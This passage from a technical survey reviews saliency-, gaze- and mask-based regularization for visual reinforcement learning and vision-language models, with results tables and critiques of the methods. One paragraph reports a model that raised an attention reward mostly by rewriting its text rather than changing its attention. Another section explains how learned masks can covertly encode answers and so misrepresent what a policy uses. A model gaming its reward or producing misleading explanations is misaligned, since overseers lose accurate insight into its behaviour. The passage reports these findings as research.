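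Bertoin and colleagues also relied on human judgement to choose the threshold, quickly comparing masks at several settings by eye. Keeping 5% of the pixels instead of 2% lowered the score from 569 to 457 on the hard version of pole balancing, but made no real difference in the ball task.

The SGQN paper also tests the trained agents with two attribution methods not used in training, one of which is occlusion. In examples from two tasks, the SGQN maps still lie mostly on the robot. Using different methods is a sensible way to check whether the network has merely adapted to guided backpropagation, but a few pictures cannot show how much the actions depend on the background.

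### Removing correlations from the training data

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation*, use an attribution map differently. They address features that occur together in the training data. In their example, heavier objects tend to sit lower, so a robot may learn to set its grip by height instead of weight. Their method reweights the training samples so that height and weight are no longer correlated.

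An encoder first compresses each image into a list of features $Z_1,\dots,Z_d$. To detect relationships that are not straight lines, the program applies random cosine functions to every feature and computes covariances between the results. It collects these in a matrix $\hat\Sigma_{ij}$ for each pair of features. Removing every dependence at once is hard with limited data, so a classifier $c$ decides which pairs matter most. The agent trains in several environments, with different backgrounds or different robot bodies, and the classifier learns to recognize which environment a sample came from. Its input gradient $M_i = \partial c/\partial Z_i$ is large for features that differ between environments. The sample weights $w$ then minimize

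$$\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,\big\|\hat\Sigma_{ij;w}\big\|_F^2,\qquad p_i = \frac{e^{M_i}}{\sum_k e^{M_k}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Finally, the program multiplies each sample's contribution to the policy's loss by its weight.

In one batch of 20 frames, the walker had fallen over in four frames with one background and in two with the other. After weighting, each background had about three falls, so the background no longer predicted the posture.

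Because the map describes the classifier, the policy cannot satisfy the objective by changing its own map. The method also does not assume that every change is irrelevant, since some changes, such as a longer leg, alter the correct action and the policy should respond to them. However, the method needs varied data because no weighting can separate two features that always occur together.

With new backgrounds, this method averaged 786 points over five control tasks, compared with 747 for AMBS, an earlier method that learns features meant to be independent of the background, and 676 for SGQN. The differences were larger when the robot's body changed. For bodies within the range seen in training, the new method averaged 455, compared with 326 for domain randomization, which trains on varied scenes, and 312 for SGQN. Outside that range, the averages were 451, 294 and 269. SGQN did worse than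 domain randomization when a relevant feature changed, which fits its design, because its losses encourage the agent to disregard pixels but don't help it respond correctly to a new body.

Huang and colleagues also ran their method with all pairs of features treated alike, and the return fell in both tasks. This is close to a control for the map, and it supports the idea that choosing the right features matters. In this method, though, the map helps prepare the data, so the result isn't evidence for or against training a policy on its own explanations.

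### Salience-invariant consistent policy learning

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCPL, the most direct successor to SGQN. The method has three parts. The first trains Q-values on clean and altered frames and applies SGQN's masking loss to both, using each frame's own map. The second trains the network to predict the reward and the next frame's features, again from clean and altered frames. The third penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for a clean frame and those for its altered version.

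For the third part they offer a theorem. Let $\pi_o$ and $\pi_p$ be the agent's behaviour on original and perturbed images, $\eta$ the expected return and $\varepsilon$ the largest amount by which a single action can be better or worse than the policy's average. Then, they state,

$$\eta(\pi_o) - \eta(\pi_p) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_o(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_p(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

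This bound cannot hold for small differences. In a game with a single choice, where one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, raising the probability of the good action by $\delta$ raises the return in proportion to $\delta$, but the divergence, and therefore the bound, is roughly proportional to $\delta^2$. The paper's lemmas support a different bound, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest total variation distance between the two policies (half the summed absolute difference in action probabilities). An agent that acts alike on both kinds of image therefore still earns similar returns on both. This result concerns the agent's actions, and the loss it justifies does not involve an attribution map.

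On the hard videos, SCPL averaged 853 points over three training runs, compared with 747 for SGQN. Adding only SCPL's masking part to SAC raised the score from 145 to 733, while adding only next-frame prediction raised it to 403 and adding only the penalty on actions raised it to 275. Without the masking loss, the masking part would be much the same as SVEA, which scored 467 in the same comparison. Masking therefore seems to add a good deal to the benefit of training on altered frames, though again no agent was trained with random masks.

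In the same paper, SGQN averaged 870 points and SVEA 895 when only colours changed. On three robot-arm tasks, SGQN scored higher than SVEA in training (77.4 against 65.7) but lower with new table textures (36.7 against 48.5 on the easier test and 42.0 against 46.7 on the harder one). Bertoin and colleagues had found that SGQN scored higher than SVEA on two of these tasks (24.9 against −6.1 and 64.4 against 38.6), so which method scores higher depends on the test set-up.

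In CARLA, a driving simulator, agents trained in clear weather at noon and then drove in rain or at sunset. The table gives the average distance they covered without a collision.

| Agent | Training weather | New weather | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 472 | 177 | 38% |
| SVEA | 297 | 162 | 55% |
| SGQN | 614 | 208 | 34% |
| SCPL | 643 | 352 | 55% |

SGQN drove further than SAC in new weather, but it had also driven further in training, and it kept a slightly smaller share of its training distance when the weather changed. SGQN therefore seems to drive better overall rather than generalize better.

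Sun and colleagues also measured how well each agent's map matched the task-relevant pixels in the hard videos. The F1 score was 0.341 for SAC, 0.462 for SVEA, 0.463 for SGQN and 0.566 for SCPL. SGQN's reward on these videos was 280 points higher than SVEA's, but its maps overlapped with the robot hardly any better. Their F1 scores were almost equal, and SGQN scored only slightly higher on a second measure of overlap, 0.862 to 0.833.

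*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to agents that explore before they have a reward. Its encoder learns from masked frames to predict the next state and infer the action that led to it.

### Fitting activations to human gaze

All the methods so far derive their masks from a network. GABRIL (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) instead uses human eye movements, so an early mistake by the agent cannot corrupt the mask. For each frame, GABRIL places a blurred spot where the player was looking and adds fainter, wider spots for where the player looked just before and after. The resulting gaze mask $g$ has values between 0 and 1.

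The network is an encoder $\psi$ followed by a part $h$ that chooses the action. To get a map, the program takes the absolute activations of the last convolutional layer, averages them over all channels, normalizes them across the image and enlarges the result to the size of the frame. Calling this operation $\phi$, the training loss for an observation $o$ is

$$L = L_{BC} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\,\big\|\phi(\psi(o)) - g\big\|_F^2,$$

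where $L_{BC}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the expert's action and $m$ is the number of pixels. Gaze data are needed only in training.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. They trained agents on normal frames and on frames with a symbol showing the previous action, the shortcut from the study by de Haan and colleagues. For each game and method, they trained eight networks and tested each with 100 random seeds. GABRIL beat plain imitation by 13.0% on average in the normal games and by 27.1% in the games with the symbol.

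A targeted change should produce a larger gain where there is a known shortcut, but the scores for individual games suggest that GABRIL only partly reduced the shortcut's effect. Adding the symbol lowered scores by an average of about 30% with plain imitation and about 22% with GABRIL. The loss was smaller with GABRIL in 13 of the 15 games, but most of it remained. In *Demon Attack*, for example, GABRIL's score fell from 1,123 points to 437.

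Comparing GABRIL with OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training and uses no gaze, helps separate general from targeted effects. OREO also gained 13.0% in the normal games, so that much improvement is possible without gaze data. With the symbol present, it gained only 11.3%, less than half as much as GABRIL. Gaze was apparently most useful when the agent had something specific to ignore. The paper does not test this directly by training with gaze from the wrong frames.

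In CARLA, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The score combines distance completed with penalties for events such as collisions. The near-equal gains again suggest better driving in general. Each method had only one trained network, so chance differences between runs could also have affected the results.

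Banayeeanzade and colleagues support the method with a short proof. Suppose that the expert's gaze doesn't depend on irrelevant variables such as the brake light, that the network reproduces the gaze exactly, $g = \phi(\psi(o))$, and that $\phi$ is invertible, meaning that one can recover all the encoder's features from the gaze mask. The policy is then

$$\pi(o) = h(\psi(o)) = h\big(\phi^{-1}(g)\big),$$

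a function of gaze alone, and changing the brake light cannot affect it.

They acknowledge that the last assumption fails in practice, and it must fail for the policy to be useful. An agent that knew only where a driver was looking could not tell a red light from a green one in the same place. The operation $\phi$ also discards most of the encoder's output, since it averages over channels and drops the signs. A network can therefore match the gaze mask and still carry information about the brake light, either in weak activations that the next layer amplifies or in cells over the street whose receptive field reaches the dashboard. The proof applies to an ideal case and does not guarantee the same result for the trained agents.

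### Gaze in large robot models

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends gaze regularization to vision-language-action models. People recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by steering a robot while watching its camera feed on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. An added loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the gaze and attention distributions, trains the model's attention weights rather than its activations. These weights determine how much each image patch contributes when the model processes the instruction.

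The real-robot evaluation covered 18 tasks, with 100 attempts per task and method. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and no task got worse. Half of the attempts took place in familiar scenes, where success rose from 55.8% to 66.8%. The other half took place in scenes with moved objects, changed appearances or new distractors, where it rose from 40.3% to 50.3%. The gap between the two grew from 15.5 to 16.5 percentage points, so the model improved in both settings without becoming more robust to change.

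This study includes the control that SGQN lacks. On six tasks, Pani and colleagues replaced the gaze with other targets:

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention everywhere | 49.5% |
| Image centre | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by another network | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

Pushing attention toward an arbitrary target hurt performance, so the benefit depends on which regions the loss emphasizes, not on regularizing attention in general. Together with the unchanged gap, this suggests that gaze mainly helps the model find the right object or contact point rather than ignore a shortcut. Attention weights also don't measure how much the model relies on a region, and nobody altered individual objects to see whether the actions changed.

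Too strong a loss lowers the success rate. Average success was 73.5% with the weight $\lambda$ at 0.001, 58.0% at 0.01 and 38.0% at 10. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also reports that the weakest of these settings works best. People look at many things they don't need for the next movement, and the model may need things that people see only in their peripheral vision.

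### Rewarding attention in vision-language models

Several groups in 2026 applied similar ideas to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. The usual training procedure samples several answers to a question, scores each one and makes the better ones more likely. These groups added a term to the score that depends on the attribution map. Because training only has to score the map, it doesn't need to differentiate through it.

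*Saliency-R1* (2026) gives an answer a higher reward if the model's saliency map covers the regions that people marked as relevant to the question. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) takes the regions from the model's own reasoning, using a second network to locate the objects mentioned in each step. The reward is the average attention inside those regions divided by the highest attention anywhere in the image.

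On 25 benchmarks, their model averaged 64.3, against 63.5 for the same training without the attention reward and 63.6 for their rerun of Saliency-R1. It beat the version without the reward on 16 benchmarks and lost on nine. One control run used a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image, and another used regions taken from the question. They averaged 63.4 and 63.3, no better than training without the reward. The gain therefore seems to depend on the choice of regions, but it is small, at less than one point.

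Berger and colleagues then tested whether the reward had risen because the model attended more to the objects it mentioned or because it mentioned objects it already attended to. They gave the models from before and after training identical texts, so that only attention could differ. The reward was based on two attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention weights), and in these the share of attention inside the regions the text referred to stayed at 0.462. Averaged over all heads in the same layer, it rose slightly, from 0.612 to 0.621. The reward had therefore risen mostly because the model changed its text to fit its existing attention, writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions.

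Results with attention rewards are mixed elsewhere too. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) rewarded two models for attending to the non-white parts of physics diagrams. When they added this to a reward for correct format, accuracy fell from 7.1% to 5.3% in one model and stayed at 4.5% in the other. When they added it to rewards for format and correct answers, accuracy fell from 18.3% to 17.1% in one model and rose from 8.5% to 9.7% in the other, differences within the normal variation between runs. By contrast, *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that an attention reward alone worked about as well as one combined with a reward for correct answers.

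*Faithful-MR1* (2026) ties the reward more closely to the model's reliance on the image. It hides the relevant region, finds the words whose predicted probability then changes, and rewards correct answers in which attention to the image is stronger at those words than elsewhere. This intervention selects words according to the model's dependence on the image, but the reward itself still measures attention.

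## Agents that mask their own input or attention

The agents in these benchmarks receive the whole image when they act, and training only encourages them to ignore parts of it. Other agents have a mask built into the policy that blocks some of the information at every step, during and after training. Because the mask is a step in the computation as well as an explanation, it should be less likely than a gradient map to misrepresent what the policy uses.

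The mask can come from a separate program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), for example, keeps only the moving objects that a detector finds. Other methods learn the mask during training. *DeGuV* (2025) turns depth measurements into a mask that erases irrelevant pixels from the camera image. *TransMASK* (2026), a method for imitation learning, learns a matrix that reweights the parts of a robot's state to reduce the influence of clutter in the scene.

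### A pixel mask learned from reward

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023), in *MaDi*, put a small network called the Masker in front of a SAC agent. The Masker $M$ gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the image by these values, so that the encoder $f$ receives

$$f\big(s \odot M(s)\big).$$

A mask value near 0 turns its pixel almost black. The Masker adds only 0.2% more weights to the agent. It learns from the same loss that trains the Q-values, with no sparsity penalty or other loss of its own.

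Hiding a pixel that the Q-value depends on raises this loss, so training should leave that pixel visible. Grooten and colleagues attribute the Masker's hiding of other pixels to data augmentation. Like SVEA, their agent trains on frames blended with random photographs as well as the original frames. A background pixel's colour therefore varies between replays of the same state, while the correct Q-value stays the same. Darkening the pixel removes this variation and makes the Q-value easier to predict.

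Their ablation supports this explanation. The table gives average scores on the hard videos over six control tasks, with five training runs each.

| | Clean frames only | With blended frames |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 (SAC) | 481 (SVEA) |
| Learned mask | 183 | 664 (MaDi) |

The mask added 8 points without the blended frames and 183 points with them. In the training scene, MaDi and SVEA scored almost the same (865 and 875), so better control in general doesn't explain the gain. The kind of augmentation also matters. With frames distorted by random filters instead of blended with photographs, MaDi scored only 156 on the hard videos, less than plain SAC.

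SGQN averaged 626 on the same hard videos. MaDi did better at balancing a pole (827 against 703) but worse at spinning an object (358 against 554) and walking (504 against 718). On a benchmark that also moves the camera and changes the robot's colour, MaDi and SGQN scored about the same (459 and 473).

Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move its camera toward a red dot on a screen. On the plain white training screen, MaDi earned 1.95 points per step at the end of an episode and SVEA earned 1.18. With videos playing behind the dot, they earned 0.74 and 0.47, so both agents kept roughly 40% of their training reward. MaDi's mask made the arm more accurate in both settings but no less sensitive to the change in background. The researchers chose videos without strong reds, so a mask that keeps anything red would have worked. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the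 agent could find the dot among other red things.

The MaDi paper defines a pixel as a distraction if the optimal action and Q-value stay the same whatever value that pixel takes, and says that distractions can be safely masked. This holds for masking one such pixel, but not for masking all of them together. A pole's angle is still clear when any one of its pixels changes, so each pixel fits the definition, but masking them all would remove the pole. MaDi avoids this problem in practice because its loss depends on the whole masked image.

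A dark area in a MaDi mask also does not prove that the policy ignores those pixels. The function that produces the mask values never outputs exactly zero, so a darkened pixel keeps its information at lower contrast, and later layers can amplify it. Grooten and colleagues tried masks that were strictly 0 or 1 but found them harder to train.

### Closing links inside an attention network

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, use masks that are strictly 0 or 1 and place them inside the network. Their starting point is that in many games a few parts of the screen determine the next action, though which parts they are changes from moment to moment. The policy works as follows:

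1. A convolutional network turns the frame into $n$ feature vectors, called tokens, one for each cell of a grid. The program adds each token's position.
2. In an attention layer, every token gathers information from the others. Before it does, a separate part of the layer computes an open-or-closed decision for every pair of tokens.
3. Closed links get an attention weight of exactly zero, and the program rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
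4. A last attention step, with a mask of its own, merges the tokens into one vector, from which the policy chooses an action.

The decision in step 2 is a random draw,

$$M^l_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\Big(\sigma\big((Q^l_m K_m^{l\top})_{ij} + \beta\big)\Big),$$

where $l$ is the layer and $M^l_{ij}=1$ means that token $i$ can receive information from token $j$. The product of $Q^l_m$ and $K^l_m$ gives a learned score for the pair, $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how many links are open at the start. A random draw has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation to calculate how the weights should change.

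Closing a direct link is not enough to cut off a token, because its information may take a detour through other tokens. The method therefore counts all the open paths from input to output:

$$A^{\text{out}} = M^{\text{out}}\,(M^L + I)\cdots(M^2+I)(M^1 + I).$$

The identity matrix $I$ is included because each layer also passes every token directly to the next layer. Suppose there is one layer and three tokens, showing the player, a ball and a cloud. The only open links run from the ball's token to the player's token and from the player's token to the output. Two paths then reach the output, one from the player and one from the ball through the player, and none from the cloud. With every link open there would be 12 paths, so the open share is one sixth.

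Training adds the loss

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\alpha - \frac{|A^{\text{out}}|}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $|A^{\text{out}}|$ is the number of open paths, $\mu$ is the largest possible number and $\alpha$ is the share that should stay open, normally 5%. The loss rises if the network opens too many paths or too few.

Horsch and colleagues tested the method on ten games from Procgen, a benchmark with procedurally generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels of a game and then played 100 new ones. There were ten training runs per method. The table compares the sparse policy with the same attention network without masks.

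| Game | New levels, no mask | New levels, sparse | Training levels, no mask | Training levels, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 3.85 | 10.95 | 5.33 | 13.24 |
| Bigfish | 11.32 | 21.61 | 14.42 | 26.51 |
| Coinrun | 8.42 | 8.84 | 9.68 | 9.51 |
| Maze | 4.88 | 5.41 | 5.78 | 9.77 |

The sparse policy had a higher average return on new levels in all ten games, but the gains in coinrun and maze were small. In dodgeball and bigfish it also did much better on the training levels, so it played better overall rather than only losing less on new levels. In dodgeball the generalization gap grew from 1.48 to 2.29, though the share of its training return that the agent kept on new levels rose from 72% to 83%.

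Horsch and colleagues attribute the difference between games to how much of the screen a player needs. A dodgeball player mostly reacts to what is nearby, while a player in a maze needs almost the whole map. In dodgeball, every level of sparsity they tried helped. This is consistent with irrelevant information doing harm, but randomly closing links during training might also help, regardless of which links are closed. The paper has no run with links closed at random.

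### Whether the mask itself generalizes

Horsch and colleagues argue that methods such as MaDi, which use a network to compute a mask from the image, may hide the wrong things in a new scene because nothing guarantees how the network will behave on images unlike those in training. The first layer of their own method sets the probability of opening each link from only two of the $n$ tokens, so if the same two tokens appear in a new level, the probability is the same, whatever else is on the screen. Later layers use tokens that already contain information from other parts of the image, but if the earlier layers are sparse, those tokens depend on only a few parts.

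The researchers also tested an attention network with a MaDi-style pixel mask. Compared with no mask, this raised the average return on new levels in four games and lowered it in six. A sample picture from dodgeball shows this agent attending to its surroundings in a training level but to seemingly meaningless areas in a new one.

Two things weaken this evidence. Horsch and colleagues mention no image augmentation in these runs, and without augmentation MaDi's mask had added almost nothing on the control tasks either. Also, MaDi's Masker has three layers of 3-by-3 filters, so each mask value depends only on a 7-by-7-pixel patch of one frame, not on the whole image as their argument suggests. The Masker can still give an unfamiliar patch the wrong value, but changes outside the patch can't affect that value.

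### How a mask can give away the answer

A more serious objection is that the shape of a mask is itself information. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied classifiers made of two networks. A selector chooses which features to keep, and a predictor classifies the input from what is left. The two train together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid x \text{ masked by } s) - \lambda\,|s|\big],$$

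where $s$ is the selector's mask, $|s|$ the number of features it keeps and $\lambda$ the price of each feature.

In a small example of the problem, each image is a square of four pixels, two white and two black, which gives six possible images. An image's class is the direction in which its two white pixels line up (vertical, horizontal or diagonal), and each class has two images. Every pixel is white in one image of each class and black in the other, so a predictor that knew only one pixel's colour would be right a third of the time, no better than guessing.

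The two networks now train together, with hidden pixels shown in grey. The selector sees the whole image, so it can identify the class and then keep the top-left pixel for vertical, the top-right for horizontal and the bottom-left for diagonal. The predictor classifies every image correctly just by detecting which corner isn't grey. Anyone who took the mask as an explanation would conclude that the top-right pixel shows that a pair is horizontal.

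Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours this. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature. Each class can then have its own single-feature mask, which is enough for perfect predictions, and keeping more features would only increase the penalty.

Masks have also encoded the answer in practice. On handwritten digits, a method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping one pixel per image, almost matching the 97.8% of a network that had all the pixels. To test how much the kept pixels revealed about the digit, the researchers built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on images with random pixels hidden. Random masks carry no information about the digit, so EVAL-X has to learn from the visible pixels. Its accuracy on the pixels that L2X had kept was 11.4%, about chance. Training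 a new predictor on L2X's masked images would not have exposed the problem, because that predictor could also have learned to read the digit from L2X's choice of pixel.

A mask can also hide the most important feature. Suppose a driving agent should watch the crossing traffic when a signal is off and the car in front when the signal is on. A selector can show whichever matters and leave out the signal, because the choice of what to show already reveals the signal's state. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favors leaving out features like the signal, which only determine which other features matter.

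### Proposed remedies

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor only on randomly masked inputs, so it never learns to decode the selector's masks. The selector then learns which parts of the input to show the predictor. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% when measured with EVAL-X.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, object that this does not remove the cause of leakage, since the selector can still base its choice on what it hides. They prove that a mask leaks nothing if and only if the probability of choosing it depends solely on the values of the features it keeps. Their method starts with everything hidden and reveals features in rounds. Each choice depends only on what earlier rounds revealed, and revealed features are never hidden again. This rules out leakage,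 but the first choice cannot depend on the input. A game-playing agent would have to start searching for moving objects without information about the current frame.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, let both networks train together but change what the predictor receives in place of hidden features:

$$z = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \hat x .$$

Here $m$ is the mask, with values between 0 and 1, and $\hat x$ contains values drawn at random from other examples. The predictor gets no grey pixels, which makes it harder to detect what the mask has hidden.

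They tested this on artificial data in which the sign of one feature, the switch, decides which other features determine the class. L2X marked the switch as important in about 58% of cases, and INVASE, another method that trains the two networks together, in about 51%. Their theory predicts a figure near 50% for a network that exploits the leak. Such a network can, for example, hide the switch whenever it is positive, and the predictor can then treat a missing switch as positive. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median of 100%. On credit-card records with strongly correlated features, Hide&Seek identified the important features better than INVASE in the three tests with a switch, but much worse in one of the three tests without one.

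Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the mask is strictly 0 or 1 and the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. But they treat the set of visible features as fixed, when the selector chooses it based on the input. Suppose the input is 100 coin flips and the class is whether the number of heads is odd or even. The selector could keep all the heads when the number is odd and all the tails when it is even. With fresh flips in place of the hidden ones, the predictor receives about 75 heads if the class is odd and about 25 if it is even, which reveals the class. This code uses about half of the features, so a strong sparsity penalty would discourage it, but random replacement alone doesn't prevent it.

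In practice, the method draws each replacement separately. A pixel taken from another image often clashes with its neighbours, so a network might still detect which pixels were replaced.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of these misleading explanations as ones that predict the answer better than the values they show should allow.

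### When this could happen in an agent

An agent could develop such a code if its masking network trains together with the policy, receives the information it hides, and produces masks whose shape the policy can detect. A sparsity penalty can encourage this, because a code can incur a smaller penalty than showing the features themselves. For example, the driving agent that brakes when a dashboard light is on could learn a mask that covers the dashboard in every frame and also covers a lamp post whenever the light is on. The policy would then brake when the lamp post is missing. The map would show no reliance on the light, even though switching the light on would still make the car brake.

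Policies can act on the shape of a mask. *Prompt Re-Specification and Target-Mask Availability in Mask-Conditioned Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone-landing policy whose only visual input is the three latest black-and-white masks of the platform. One version of the object-centric method for Atari fills the box around each object with white, so the agent gets positions and sizes but no colours. In both designs the shapes are meant to show where the objects are, whereas in the driving example the missing lamp post would carry information about something other than its own location.

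MaDi is unlikely to encode a whole decision in this way, because it has no sparsity penalty and a window of 7 by 7 pixels usually contains too little information to determine the right action.

The policies of Horsch and colleagues come closer to meeting the conditions. Their masks are strictly 0 or 1 and are trained together with the policy, and a loss limits the number of open paths. Whether a link opens or closes also depends on the contents of both tokens. The links from the brake-light token could therefore close when the light is on and open when it is off, and the policy could brake when the token is missing. The path count includes only paths along open links, so it would be zero for the light whenever the light makes the car brake. Horsch and colleagues did not test for leakage, so it is unknown whether any of their agents do this.

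One could adapt EVAL-X to check this by training a second network to predict the agent's actions from randomly masked frames, then testing it on frames masked by the agent. If it predicted the actions much worse than the agent's policy network does from the same masked frames, the masks would probably be carrying extra information. REAL-X would be harder to adapt, because an agent that has to act with random parts of the image hidden would probably play badly and collect poor training data.

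### Sparse does not mean relevant

Even a mask that leaks no information can highlight the wrong feature, because a sparsity penalty limits how much of the input the policy uses, not which parts. The brake light fills one patch of the image, while driving properly requires many. If the light always comes on when the driver brakes in the recordings, the policy can predict braking equally well from the light or from those many patches, so a penalty on the number of patches favours the light. Such a penalty would not stop a policy from using the previous-action symbol in the Atari tests either.

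The loss used by Horsch and colleagues also discourages opening too few paths, but this does not prevent a shortcut. The loss doesn't depend on where the paths start, so the network can open them from anywhere. The researchers expect that with too much sparsity the policy will again overfit to small, specific details that don't carry over to new levels.

The maze results show that a policy may need little information to overfit. Eight patches that each contain either wall or open floor can form 256 patterns, in principle enough to tell 200 training levels apart. A policy could recognize the level from a few such patches and recall the route. With about 5% of its paths open, the sparse agent scored 9.77 out of 10 on the training mazes but 5.41 on new ones. An ordinary convolutional policy showed a similar gap, scoring 9.26 on the training mazes and 4.69 on new ones, so sparsity probably did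 not cause the overfitting, though it did not prevent it.

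## Experiments that check whether the mask explains the gain

Researchers can test whether a regularizer's gain comes from its relevance mask by retraining with the same loss and data but with masks that mark irrelevant or random parts of the image. An equal gain would suggest that the regularizer has a general effect that doesn't depend on marking the relevant parts. The clearest experiment of this kind comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a network chooses an answer to a question about a photograph.

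### Random masks in visual question answering

A network can often answer such questions without using the photograph, because some answers are more common than others. The dataset VQA-CPv2 penalizes this guessing by giving answers different frequencies in training and in the test. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training questions but less common in the test.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to make the network use the image more. Both build on a network called UpDn, which receives the image as a list of regions from an object detector, each described by a vector $v_i$. They measure how much region $i$ matters for answer $a$ by an input gradient, summed over the entries $k$ of the vector:

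$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial P(a \mid \text{image, question})}{\partial v_{ik}} .$$

HINT penalizes the network if these scores rank the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR divides the regions into important and unimportant ones. It adds one penalty if an unimportant region scores higher for the right answer than an important one, and another if the region that scores highest for the right answer scores even higher for a wrong answer.

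Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with human, irrelevant and random importance scores. The irrelevant scores were 1 minus the human scores, so the least relevant region scored highest. The random scores were either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives average percent accuracy over five runs. The last column is for VQAv2, a dataset in which the answer frequencies do not shift.

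| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human scores | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, redrawn random scores | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human scores | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, redrawn random scores | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
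| Zero-answer penalty, no scores | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, the choice of scores changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. Random scores that changed on every pass raised accuracy about as much as human scores did, even though such random scores cannot train a network to focus on any particular part of the image.

The gain may come from a weaker fit to the training data, since all versions scored 8 to 14 points lower than the unregularized network on the training questions. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a network which had learned to use the right regions would do well on both training and test questions. They think the losses disturb the fit enough to make the network forget which answers were common in training. This helps when answer frequencies change between training and test but hurts when they stay the same,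 as in VQAv2, where accuracy did fall. That fall depends partly on the set-up. The researchers fine-tuned only on questions with human annotations (9% of the data for HINT), and fine-tuning on all the questions gave a small improvement instead.

A breakdown by type of question supports this explanation. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and to 70.3% with SCR, and redrawn random scores raised it further, to 67.1% and 74.7% respectively. A network that outputs "no" less often gains accuracy on these questions whether or not it uses the image. Accuracy on number questions, which usually require finding and counting objects, stayed between 11% and 14% in every version.

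To test the idea directly, the researchers built a penalty that doesn't involve the image. It is added to normal training and pushes the network to give every answer, including the right one, a score of zero. With the penalty applied to only 1% of the training questions, the network reached 48.9%, about the same as with SCR.

They also measured how often two versions were both right or both wrong on the same test question. By this measure, HINT with human scores agreed with the wrong-score versions on 90% to 92% of questions and with the unregularized network on 84%. The two versions with random scores agreed with each other on 97%, so the human scores probably had some effect, although the paper doesn't report how often two runs with the same human scores agree.

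The human scores also changed the maps slightly. Shrestha and colleagues measured the share of right answers for which the network's most sensitive region was not among the three that people considered most relevant. With human scores, this share was 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR, and it was higher with wrong scores. The small improvement in HINT's map had no measurable effect on accuracy, and almost all of the accuracy gain came from a general change rather than from the better map.

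This result doesn't directly apply to an agent that relies on a dashboard light. In VQA-CPv2 the shortcut is in the question, while the masks mark regions of the image, so no mask could have covered it. A mask might matter more when it covers the misleading feature.

### Losses that depend on the right mask

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept that criticism of the earlier methods but report gains that disappear with random masks. They add four losses to ordinary training:

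- The sufficiency loss trains the network to give the right answer when it receives only the relevant objects.
- The uncertainty loss trains it to spread its probability evenly over all answers when it receives only the irrelevant objects.
- The invariance loss is an attribution penalty on the irrelevant objects.
- The alignment loss rewards similarity between the attribution map and the human mask.

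The program hides an object by replacing every number in that object's vector with −1. The sufficiency and uncertainty losses therefore change the network's input, while the invariance and alignment losses act on the network's map.

The researchers tested UpDn on three datasets, again with different answer frequencies in the training and test sets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, while GQA and VQA-HAT use photographs. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

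| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random objects | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
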